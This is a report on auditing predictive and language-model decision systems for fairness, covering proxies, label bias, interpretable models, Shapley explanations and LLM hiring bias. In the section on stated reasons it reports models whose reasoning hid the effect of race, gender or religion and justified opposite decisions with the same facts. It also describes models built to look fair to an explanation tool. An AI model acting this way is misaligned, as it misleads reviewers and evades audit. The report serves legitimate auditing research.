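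Evidence also suggests that some predictive programmes help. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study found that Wisconsin's system for spotting pupils at risk of dropping out had little or no effect. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics, take a more conditional position. They accept that prediction is enough if one action would help everybody, and that an organisation may have moral reasons to put the people at greatest risk first, even if others would benefit more.

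Other research compares helping selected individuals with helping whole units, such as schools. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Ali Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals works better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. If the pupils in difficulty are concentrated in a few schools, a city can find most of them without scoring individual pupils.

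The critics selected eight prominent cases, so their evidence does not show that nearly all predictive systems fail. For one case, a life insurance score, the evidence for every flaw is partial or circumstantial. The critics blame this on developers' secrecy, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers but does not prove that the flaws exist. That burden seems fairest where a system can penalise people who have no other provider, as in welfare. The benefit score falls just outside the critics' definition because it is used to find existing errors, but their question about what to do still applies. If most errors are honest mistakes, a clearer form might prevent more of them than investigations would find.

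### Questions to ask of each input

If the office still wants a model, it can go through the proposed inputs one by one. Lawyers should check whether the office can legally use each input for this purpose, since data collected for one purpose may not be legal to use for another.

The office should then check whether the input is accurate. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated income over a rolling month, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Jacobs and Wallach suggest the developers could have caught this error by checking whether a claimant's income stayed the same when the month began on a different day. A correct value can also be misleading. An American assessor recorded that a disabled man had no foot problems, which was true because he was an amputee, and an automated system used such answers to decide on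 his care.

The input must also be available when the system makes its decision. If staff usually filled in a field such as "payments suspended" after finding an error, the field would predict errors well in old files but would be blank for new claimants. The office can check for this by comparing the date of each entry with the date of the decision it is supposed to inform.

Someone should also be able to explain why an input is relevant. *When is Automated Decision Making Legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. If the only local shop sells large sizes in blue and small sizes in red, and runners with bigger feet are faster, colour will predict speed until the shop changes its stock. A stated reason helps people recognise when a pattern like this is likely to stop holding. Requiring proof that an input causes the outcome would be too strict,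 because few organisations could supply it for any input.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that including an irrelevant feature can do harm when the label differs systematically from the outcome people care about, although many analysts assume the model will ignore such a feature. Two people might have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods have little effect on conduct, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes there to build up the same record. But the police are also more likely to arrest that person again. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore give a higher score to the person who is less likely to commit a crime.

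Call the true outcome Y, the label Y′, the feature in question Z and the other features X. The rule is to leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it correlates with Y and Y′ in opposite directions. As long as the prediction is linear in Z, leaving it out cannot increase the average squared error in predicting Y. The office can calculate the correlation with Y′ but usually has to argue about the correlation with Y, because nobody has recorded Y. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, extra features generally help.

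Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic copy of the hospital data behind the study of medical costs and illness. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic facts. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

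The fairness of using an input depends partly on whether people can control it. People cannot change their country of birth, and some cannot afford to move to a better neighbourhood. Many American states limit how far car insurers may penalise customers for the financial effects of events such as a spouse's death. But people can also manipulate features that are easy to change. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to send them a message, and defendants can easily guess which answer will help them. An office may therefore prefer features that people can change only by doing what it wants, such as reporting their income on time.

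### How to measure a proxy

The last check is whether the input is a proxy for a protected characteristic. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 claimants in another city belong to an ethnic minority, group M. In the past year, 200 people in group M moved, as did 120 of the other 600. Group M therefore makes up 62.5 per cent of the 320 movers, compared with 40 per cent of all claimants. If the office flagged everyone who moved, it would flag 50 per cent of group M, 2.5 times the rate of 20 per cent for everyone else.

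This shows that moving helps predict group membership, but not whether it also helps predict errors. To find out, the office has to compare movers with non-movers within each group. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Claimants | Errors if moving only indicates the group | Errors if moving predicts errors in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Group M, moved (200) | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
| Group M, did not move (200) | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) |
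| Others, moved (120) | 6 (5%) | 18 (15%) |
| Others, did not move (480) | 24 (5%) | 24 (5%) |
| Everyone who moved (320) | 46 (14.4%) | 48 (15%) |
| Everyone who did not move (680) | 64 (9.4%) | 34 (5%) |

Movers have more errors overall in both columns, but in the middle column, moving makes no difference within either group. The feature helps the model there only because it lets the office treat group M as more suspicious without naming the group, so the office should drop the feature.

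In the right-hand column, movers are three times as likely as non-movers to have an error, whichever group they belong to. The feature therefore helps to predict errors, but if the office used it to flag claims, it would investigate 47 per cent of the people in group M whose claims were correct, compared with 18 per cent of such people outside group M. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an investigation does to people and on whether the office could find errors some other way.

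Both comparisons depend on the label. If investigators search harder through group M's files, the recorded errors will reflect the extra searching as well as the actual errors. Features that look harmless alone can act as proxies in combination, so the office should also check how well all the proposed features together predict membership of group M.

### Why deleting a protected characteristic is not enough

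Organisations often respond to worries about discrimination by removing the protected characteristic from the data, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, explain that this approach cannot guarantee an end to discrimination, because the remaining features may act as proxies. *Bias in AI systems* (2026) mentions evidence of this in credit scoring.

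A short calculation shows how the information gets back in. Suppose the following equation describes errors:

Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + e

Y is 1 if a claim has an error and 0 if not, X₁ is 1 for people who moved, and X₂ is 1 for members of group M. The weights are b₁ and b₂, a is a constant, and e is everything else, which we assume is unrelated to X₁ and X₂. Because X₁ and X₂ correlate, we can also write X₂ = c + dX₁ + u. Here d is the slope of X₂ on X₁, or how much more common group M is among movers than among non-movers, and u is what remains. Now delete X₂ by putting the second equation into the first:

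Y = (a + b₂c) + (b₁ + b₂d)X₁ + (b₂u + e)

After the deletion, the weight on moving changes from b₁ to b₁ + b₂d. In the table's middle column, moving has no effect of its own, so b₁ = 0. Group M's error rate is 15 percentage points higher, so b₂ = 0.15. Group M makes up 62.5 per cent of movers and 29.4 per cent of non-movers, so d = 0.331. The weight on moving therefore rises from 0 to 0.15 × 0.331, or about 0.05, which is the gap between 14.4 and 9.4 per cent in the bottom two rows.

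The formula is exact for linear regression. More complicated models have no single weight to inspect, but they can also recover the missing information from other features, often more fully because they combine many of them. Instead of leaving X₂ out, an analyst could train the model with it and then give every claimant the same value of X₂ when calculating scores. This keeps the weight on moving at b₁, but the office must know which claimants in its archive belong to group M. Many offices do not know this, and some may not be allowed to record it.

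### Whether to collect protected data

People who want offices to collect such data for testing argue that nobody can calculate the 2.5 in the example without it. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had this problem.

Opponents worry that an office might use the data for other purposes. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is plausible that officials will use ethnic data to choose targets. The data could also leak, and people who have had bad experiences with officials may refuse to answer. If many refuse, the test will be least reliable for the people it is meant to protect.

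The categories can also be misleading. Bian and You note that most fairness measures are designed for one characteristic with two values. An office that divides its claimants into "minority" and "majority" could miss harm to one small community, or to women within it.

An agency can sometimes test a system without holding the sensitive data itself. A statistics office can match the system's flags with its own records and return only totals, as happened with DUO. This suits a test before launch, which needs counts rather than names. However, totals for very small groups may be unreliable or reveal who is in them. A voluntary, anonymous survey avoids matching records, but its results depend on who replies. Guessing origin or sex from names requires no new questions, but the guesses can be wrong, and they create sensitive labels that people never agreed to. For a public agency, a separate statistics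 office seems the best of these options, provided the agency cannot get the individual records back.

### Written records and automatic selection

These checks are not much use to an outside reviewer unless the answers are written down. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations from 2024, asks the makers of a dataset to state who chose the labels, what they called them and how they produced them. It also asks them to identify labels at high risk of bias, such as those that depend on somebody's discretion or stand in for something else, and to describe any attempt to reduce that bias.

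An office can keep a similar record for each feature. For "moved in the past year", it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Address register, which staff update when a claimant reports a move |
| Available at the time of decision | Usually, but some reports arrive weeks late |
| Reason for use | Rent changes after a move, and people may forget to report the new amount |
| Other possible explanation | The change-of-address form is confusing |
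| Effect on groups | Flags group M at 2.5 times the rate of other claimants |
| Evidence within groups | Too few random checks to tell |
| Decision | Leave out until the office has tested a clearer form |
| Responsible | Head of benefits, who will review the decision in six months |

A reviewer can dispute the entries. For example, a welfare adviser might know that claimants report moves promptly and that the office takes weeks to process the reports. The record should also list rejected features and the reasons for rejecting them, so that a later team does not bring them back without knowing those reasons.

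Software can select features without such reasons. One common method, the lasso, adds a penalty for large weights when it fits a model. This pushes the weights of many features to exactly zero, and the analyst keeps the rest. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as a recent move and a short lease, the software may keep either one, and a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. The remaining features helped to predict the label in one set of records, but that doesn't mean anyone considered whether they were fair. In the policing example, the software would keep the neighbourhood because it predicts arrests.

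In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight tools that automate much of model building. Most gave users little help spotting proxies and little control over fairness settings, and users often could not trace what had been done about fairness. The tools are aimed partly at people without data science training, who are the least likely to notice a proxy on their own.

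Automatic selection may still find a helpful feature nobody had thought of, or show that an intrusive one adds nothing. The office can keep these benefits by approving the list of candidates before the software sees it, and then requiring a written reason for each feature the software selects. Keeping the list short may not reduce accuracy much. Liu and colleagues describe a scientific competition to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades from a large study of American families. The complex models did about as well as simple ones that used a few variables chosen by people who knew the subject. An office can train both kinds on its own records and see how much accuracy the extra features add.

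## Testing how a trained model uses its inputs

A written reason for each input sets out what the office expects a model to learn from it. Once the model is trained, and before any claimant gets a letter, the office can use old records to check what the model learned. The methods depend on whether people can read the model directly, and whether it works from a list of features or from free text.

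### Models that people can read

A generalized additive model is a model whose score is a sum of separate curves, one per feature:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the outcome, and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability. Each x is a feature, and each f is a curve that turns the feature's value into points. The constant b₀ sets the starting level. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which the points add up, usually the logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because the points add up, a reader can see everything the model does with a feature from its curve. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features, which people can read as coloured maps.

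In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such models to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Of these patients, 10.86 per cent died, which means odds of 0.122. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points, which multiplies the odds by 1.42. If a patient's other features add nothing, the predicted risk of death is then 14.7 per cent. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27 points and lowers the risk to 8.5 per cent.

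The model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, although patients with asthma did better only because they usually went straight to intensive care. Researchers had found the same pattern in the 1990s, when a system that learned written rules from pneumonia records produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. Their most accurate model was a neural network, which had presumably learned the same thing, but nobody could read it. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma. However, they worried that it might have learned similar patterns about other patients, such as pregnant women, and they had no way to find these patterns. They chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate.

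The 2015 model showed that this worry was reasonable. Its curves also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier and more intensive care. Nobody had noticed these effects in the 1990s. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which led the researchers to find that the data contained no values in that range. Staff had entered 0 for the 91 per cent of patients whose heart rate they assumed was normal or had not measured.

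An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same special care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. It suits insurers because they want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but a doctor has to decide what care to give.

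Readable models need not be less accurate. The additive model with pairs of features ranked a patient who died above one who survived 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 and 84.9 per cent for two kinds of model made of many decision trees. But an office that wants someone to read every curve needs a short list of features, because a model with thousands of curves is readable only in principle. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the researchers had 3,956 features. Rather than present the whole model, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients.

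### Editing a model by hand

People can also change a curve they disagree with. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe GAM Changer, a program that displays each curve and lets users redraw it with a mouse. They used it on a pneumonia model trained on the same records. A machine learning researcher made the edits during a video call, after discussing each one with a physician and two other researchers.

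The team first looked at age. The predicted risk of death jumped by 4.89 per cent between ages 86 and 87, and they feared that patients just below the jump would miss out on care, so they replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line. Predicted risk also fell sharply after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. This might have been a quirk of a very small sample, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The team had no good evidence that these patients were safer, so they raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients.

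They then set the effect of asthma to zero. They called this a conservative edit, since asthma arguably should raise the risk. Setting a finished curve to zero does not change the other curves. If they had deleted the feature and retrained the model, correlated features such as wheezing could have taken over part of its effect, just as moving house took over the effect of belonging to group M. Even after the edit, the model could still underrate the risk for a patient who has both asthma and chronic lung disease, unless somebody also corrected the second curve.

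An edit can also cause new errors. The edit for people over 100 affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two who had survived. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, which a user could easily overlook, so GAM Changer also shows accuracy for the people an edit affects and how they differ from everyone else. The 28 patients were disproportionately women, because women live longer.

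These figures don't show whether an edit is right. If accuracy on old records falls after someone removes the asthma effect, the reason may only be that those records include the effect of intensive care. But old records don't show that the doctors' version is better either. The team planned to study a second edited model, for the blood infection sepsis, in a large hospital. They had edited that model to favor false alarms over missed cases. For prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger, they would have favored missed cases instead.

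People looking at the same curve may also disagree about what to do. Seven data scientists tried the program on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt relative to their income. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable raising them before talking to finance experts.

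GAM Changer keeps a history of such decisions. It saves each edit with the time, an identifier and a message in which the user can explain the reason, and it can restore any earlier version. Users have to confirm every edit before they can save the model. One participant expected the history to help with the documents that the company's auditors review. The history also makes a bad edit easier to trace, but it does not prevent one. The developers acknowledge that someone could still use the program to introduce bias or manipulate predictions.

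### Models that people cannot read

Opaque models can learn the same patterns. In an earlier paper, *GAM Changer*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) note that two models made of many decision trees also predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients over 100, but that this was harder to detect. These models have no curve to look at, so people have to run experiments on them.

The benefits office can illustrate four common experiments. Suppose one claimant in five moved in the past year, and that these claimants all have short leases while nobody else does. The model receives both features, but it adds 3 points for moving and ignores the lease, so the average score is 0.6.

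The office can leave out a feature, retrain the model and see how much accuracy the model loses. This tests whether the office needs the feature. If the office leaves out moving, the new model will use the lease instead and be just as accurate.

It can also keep the trained model and shuffle one column, so that each claimant gets another claimant's value at random. The loss of accuracy measures how much this particular model relies on the feature. Shuffling the moves would make the scores worse, while shuffling the leases would change nothing.

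The journalists' test in Rotterdam is a third experiment. It changes one feature for the same person and measures that feature's direct effect on the person's score. Moving changed the score by 3 points, and the lease had no effect.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they give each of a person's features a share of the difference between that person's score and the average score. The software starts from the average, reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected score changes with each. These changes depend on the order, so the software averages each feature's changes over all possible orders or a sample of them.

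Someone who moved scores 3, so there are 2.4 points to divide. Some versions of the method take the correlation into account. If the software reveals the lease first, it infers that this person moved and credits all 2.4 points to the lease. If it reveals the lease second, the lease adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 1.2 points. Other versions ignore the correlation, so they give the lease nothing in either order and credit all 2.4 points to moving.

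| Experiment | Result for "moved" | Result for "short lease" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the feature out and retrain | No loss of accuracy | No loss of accuracy |
| Shuffle the feature | Accuracy falls | No loss of accuracy |
| Change it for the same person | 3 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value, using the correlation | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Shapley value, ignoring the correlation | 2.4 points | 0 points |

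All five rows correctly describe the same model. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that neither feature matters, although moving decides who gets 3 points. The second, third and fifth rows depend on scores for people who moved but have no short lease, and this city has no such people. A real model would have had no examples of them to learn from, so its scores for them may be meaningless.

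In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that both versions of Shapley values have serious faults. A version that uses correlations can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Some researchers consider this absurd, while others welcome it because it can expose a proxy. The result also depends on which features the analyst counts. If the analyst left the lease off the list, moving would get 2.4 points instead of 1.2, even though the scores would be identical. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different figures.

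Explanations of this kind can misrepresent what a model relies on, by accident or by design. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built models that discriminated on realistic records but behaved differently on the artificial records that a popular Shapley program creates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

An office can reduce the problem by changing correlated features together, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's language variables. It should also say which question each experiment answers. It can find out whether people on short leases get more flags by counting the flags, without needing an explanation of the model.

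### Comparing errors between groups

An office needs to know how often the model is wrong about each group, as well as how often it flags people in that group. The detection rate is the share of people with an error whom the model flags. The false alarm rate is the share of people without an error whom it flags. The office can also calculate what share of all flags are wrong. Any fault in the labels makes all of these measures less reliable.

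Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second have an error in their claim. The model has the same detection rate and false alarm rate in both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with an error | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, with an error | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, without an error | 10 | 16 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
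| False alarm rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 50% |

By the first two measures, the model treats the groups equally. By the third it does not, because a flag in the second group is as likely to be wrong as right. The reason is that the second group has more people without errors, and so more people who can set off a false alarm. If p is the share of a group with an error, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

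share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

When d and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the result has to differ too, unless the model never flags an innocent person or never detects an error.

If the office improved the model for the second group so that it still found 16 errors but wrongly flagged only 4 people, 20 per cent of flags would be wrong in both groups. But the false alarm rate in the second group would fall to 5 per cent, so an innocent person in the first group would be four times as likely to face an investigation. Flagging 50 people in each group would not help either, because the office would have to flag at least 30 of the 80 innocent people in the second group, a false alarm rate of 37.5 per cent.

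The office therefore must choose which measure matters most. If a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, the false alarm rate seems the best place to start, because it measures how likely an innocent person is to be investigated. For a programme that offers extra medical care, the detection rate matters more, since the main harm is missing someone who is ill. An investigator who wants to know how far to trust a flag needs the share of flags that are wrong. The office should choose before it sees the results, or it may pick the measure that makes its model look best.

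### Systems that read free text

People can test a language model that reads whole job applications or case files by changing a detail in the text and seeing whether the decision changes. They can't remove a feature or shuffle a column, because the model has no list of features. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending them pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

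Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. From about 6,000 real American job advertisements, they made 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or white. They prompted each model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the employer should invite the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered "yes" more often for white names, by 2.12 percentage points. It answered "yes" for only the white candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443.

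Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. In a similar test of gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though the older generation consists of a single model. They also switched off the models' reasoning, which many employers would leave on.

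A system may favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women from six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave higher estimates for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent on average. The researchers had varied the descriptions as well as the names, calling men "decisive" and women "empathetic", for example. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. An employer that tested only whom a model invites to interview would miss a gap in its salary estimates.

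A model may treat the groups that most tests cover differently from other groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using candidate profiles that stated sex, race and any disability. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than otherwise identical white ones, but they selected disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than those without a disability.

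To find the cause, the researchers compared ten models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and human norms. The training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. The earlier versions barely responded to candidates' qualifications either, so they were not fairer recruiters. In the one model family whose training data was fully open, disability appeared in the data less often than gender or race, and arguments for equality were much rarer for disabled people. That may explain the different result for disability, but the researchers did not test it by changing the data.

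Comparing two groups can also hide an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names. One model rated a finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Testers who compared only the named versions might have found little difference and missed that adding a name affected the score.

The wording around a résumé can also affect a model's decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed models not to discriminate. When the task was simple, this nearly eliminated differences by race and gender. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black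 and female candidates. In one model, the gap by race rose from 2 to 11 points. An employer therefore has to test the exact instructions it plans to use, and test again if it changes them or the supplier updates the model.

Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside the models. They recorded the numbers a model computes while reading about people of different races and genders, and calculated how these numbers differ on average. When the model then read a résumé, they set that part of its computation to the midpoint between the groups. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in four models and lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internal computations, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

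Even when names are removed from résumés, other details can reveal ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants with different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost every time. Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while activities and hobbies revealed gender. When 18 models compared or scored the résumés, those associated with Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates did worst.

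These results are the opposite of the American ones, in which minorities mostly had an advantage, so an employer cannot assume that a test from one country applies in another. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, which probably made groups easier to identify than they would be in real applications. Some details might also be relevant to a job, such as membership of a robotics club for an engineer. But in a further test of four models, résumés that differed only in the languages listed got different results, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

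### Whether the model's stated reasons help

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a reviewer who reads it may not find an improper influence on the answer. In a test by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They found 63 résumés for which changing only the race or gender changed the decision. The model's reasoning did not mention either as a factor in any of these cases.

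In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built to search for such hidden influences. The program gives a language model a few sample applications and asks which details might affect a decision. For each detail, it creates two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without, and tests whether the decisions differ more than chance would explain. Where the decision changed, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the detail. The program reports the influence as hidden if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 per cent of those cases.

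The researchers tested seven models on job applications, loans and university admissions. In hiring, hidden effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points favoured women in five models and applicants with names associated with Black people in five. One model also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In the rest, it justified opposite decisions by describing the same debts as manageable or too high.

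Models differ in how much they disclose. One detail related to race appeared in 67.5 per cent of responses from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Some of Grok's responses mentioned a person's background only to call it irrelevant. Such a remark gives a reviewer something to investigate, but does not show whether the detail affected the decision.

Asking a model to explain its decisions does not reliably make them fairer. In tests where models compared two résumés, Tan and colleagues found that requiring a short explanation before each answer slightly increased the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, from 0.065 to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models improved and others got worse, with no clear pattern.

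The program by Arcuschin and colleagues can find only influences that its language model suggests or that people add to its list. An employer could therefore ask recruiters and former applicants which details to test before the hiring system reads a real application. When the program edits a text, it may change more than the intended detail. It also cannot judge whether an influence is unfair. Speaking Spanish, for example, may be a good reason to hire someone for one job but irrelevant to another.

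## How well people recognise unfair or faulty inputs

An office can test a model thoroughly and still miss a fault if nobody recognises what the results mean. Between 2017 and 2024, several groups of researchers studied how well people notice such faults by asking them to judge lists of inputs or by planting faults in data and models. The researchers used small models with a fixed list of features, and explanation software has changed since, so their results are weaker evidence about people who review language models.

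### Which inputs people call unfair

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS, a crime-risk scoring program, collects about defendants. The researchers told respondents that judges in a Florida county use the program to help decide who can go free on bail. For each kind of information, they gave a sample question from the COMPAS questionnaire and asked respondents to rate how fair it was to use that information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

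The table shows the answers of 196 respondents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The rest of these respondents were neutral. The other 380 people, a sample more representative of the American population, ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed with one another less.

| Input | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
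| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most respondents called five of the ten inputs unfair, although none of the ten is a protected characteristic. They were nearly unanimous only about the two inputs on a defendant's own charges and record.

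To find out why people disagreed, the researchers used law, philosophy and social science to identify eight properties of an input, and asked respondents to rate each input on all eight. They then calculated how each extra point on a rating changed the odds that a person would call the input fair, with the other ratings held constant.

| Property | What respondents rated | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
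|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the input matters for this decision | 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | Whether it can lead someone to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Reliability | Whether anyone can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| Volitionality | Whether people can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| Privacy | Whether the information is private | 0.95 |
| Vicious cycle | Whether using it can create a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
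| Causes disparity | Whether using it can harm protected groups | 0.95 (no clear effect) |
| Caused by group membership | Whether belonging to a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (no clear effect) |

A single formula based on people's ratings of each input's properties correctly predicted 87 to 88 per cent of their fairness judgements. People who held the same beliefs about an input therefore mostly agreed on whether it was fair, and much of the disagreement about fairness came from differences in those beliefs. They differed most about causes, such as whether a dangerous neighbourhood makes a defendant more likely to breach bail. On a scale from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, agreement on both properties concerning protected groups was below 0.2 for every input.

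This finding is fairly encouraging for a committee that cannot agree about an input. Its members may be disagreeing about facts, some of which the benefits office can check, for example by comparing error rates for movers and non-movers within each group. The finding may be less solid than it looks, though, because people who call an input "relevant" may partly mean that it is fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed that people gave similar ratings when the survey did not mention fairness, but someone's moral view of an input could affect how relevant they think it is even without prompting.

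More worryingly, the last two rows of the table show that respondents who thought an input could harm a protected group were about as willing to call it fair as those who did not, if their other ratings matched. An office that asks a panel only whether an input is fair may therefore learn a lot about relevance but very little about proxies for protected groups, so it would have to ask about those groups separately.

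### Whether the choice of reviewers matters

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022), reports a survey of how fairness judgements differ between groups of people. It asked 329 Americans about eight inputs for the same bail decision, this time including age, gender and race. Conservative respondents considered most inputs fairer than liberal respondents did, and the two ends of the political spectrum differed by about one point on a seven-point scale. But people of all political views put the inputs in nearly the same order. A left-leaning and a right-leaning committee might therefore agree on which input to question first but disagree on how many to remove.

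People who had attended a bail hearing rated the fairness of using juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and that of using juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. Only about 48 respondents had attended a hearing, and they may have differed from the others beforehand. Age and education made no clear difference. Men rated the use of race slightly fairer than other respondents did, and white respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies slightly less fair. The researchers tested 80 combinations of a personal characteristic and an input, so a few such weak results could be due to chance.

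Michele Albach and James Wright reached a similar result in a larger study of six decisions, including loans, child protection and unemployment aid. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, Albach and Wright checked 4,536 possible links between a rating and a respondent's gender, race or education, and found 21. An office that picks reviewers only for a mix of ages and sexes may get much the same judgements as before. Someone who has been through a benefits investigation seems more likely to notice something new, though the evidence for this is limited.

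The evidence on what people consider fair in automated decision systems is mostly American. Starke, Baleis and colleagues reviewed 39 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). Twenty-three of them took place in the United States, and eleven concerned criminal justice. Dutch welfare recipients might weigh privacy or personal choice differently.

### Spotting a proxy

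Opinion surveys cannot show whether people would notice a harmful input, because their questions have no right answers. For *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) built a model with a known bias and tested 350 Americans on it. They used real records of small loans and gave each borrower an invented gender, chosen so that women had repaid late more often than men. One version of the model used gender as an input, while another instead used an invented college for each borrower, with some colleges admitting only women.

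Participants saw ten applicants, one at a time, with the model's prediction of whether each would repay on time. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart explaining how far each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. Participants made their own prediction for each applicant and later rated how fairly the model treated men and women.

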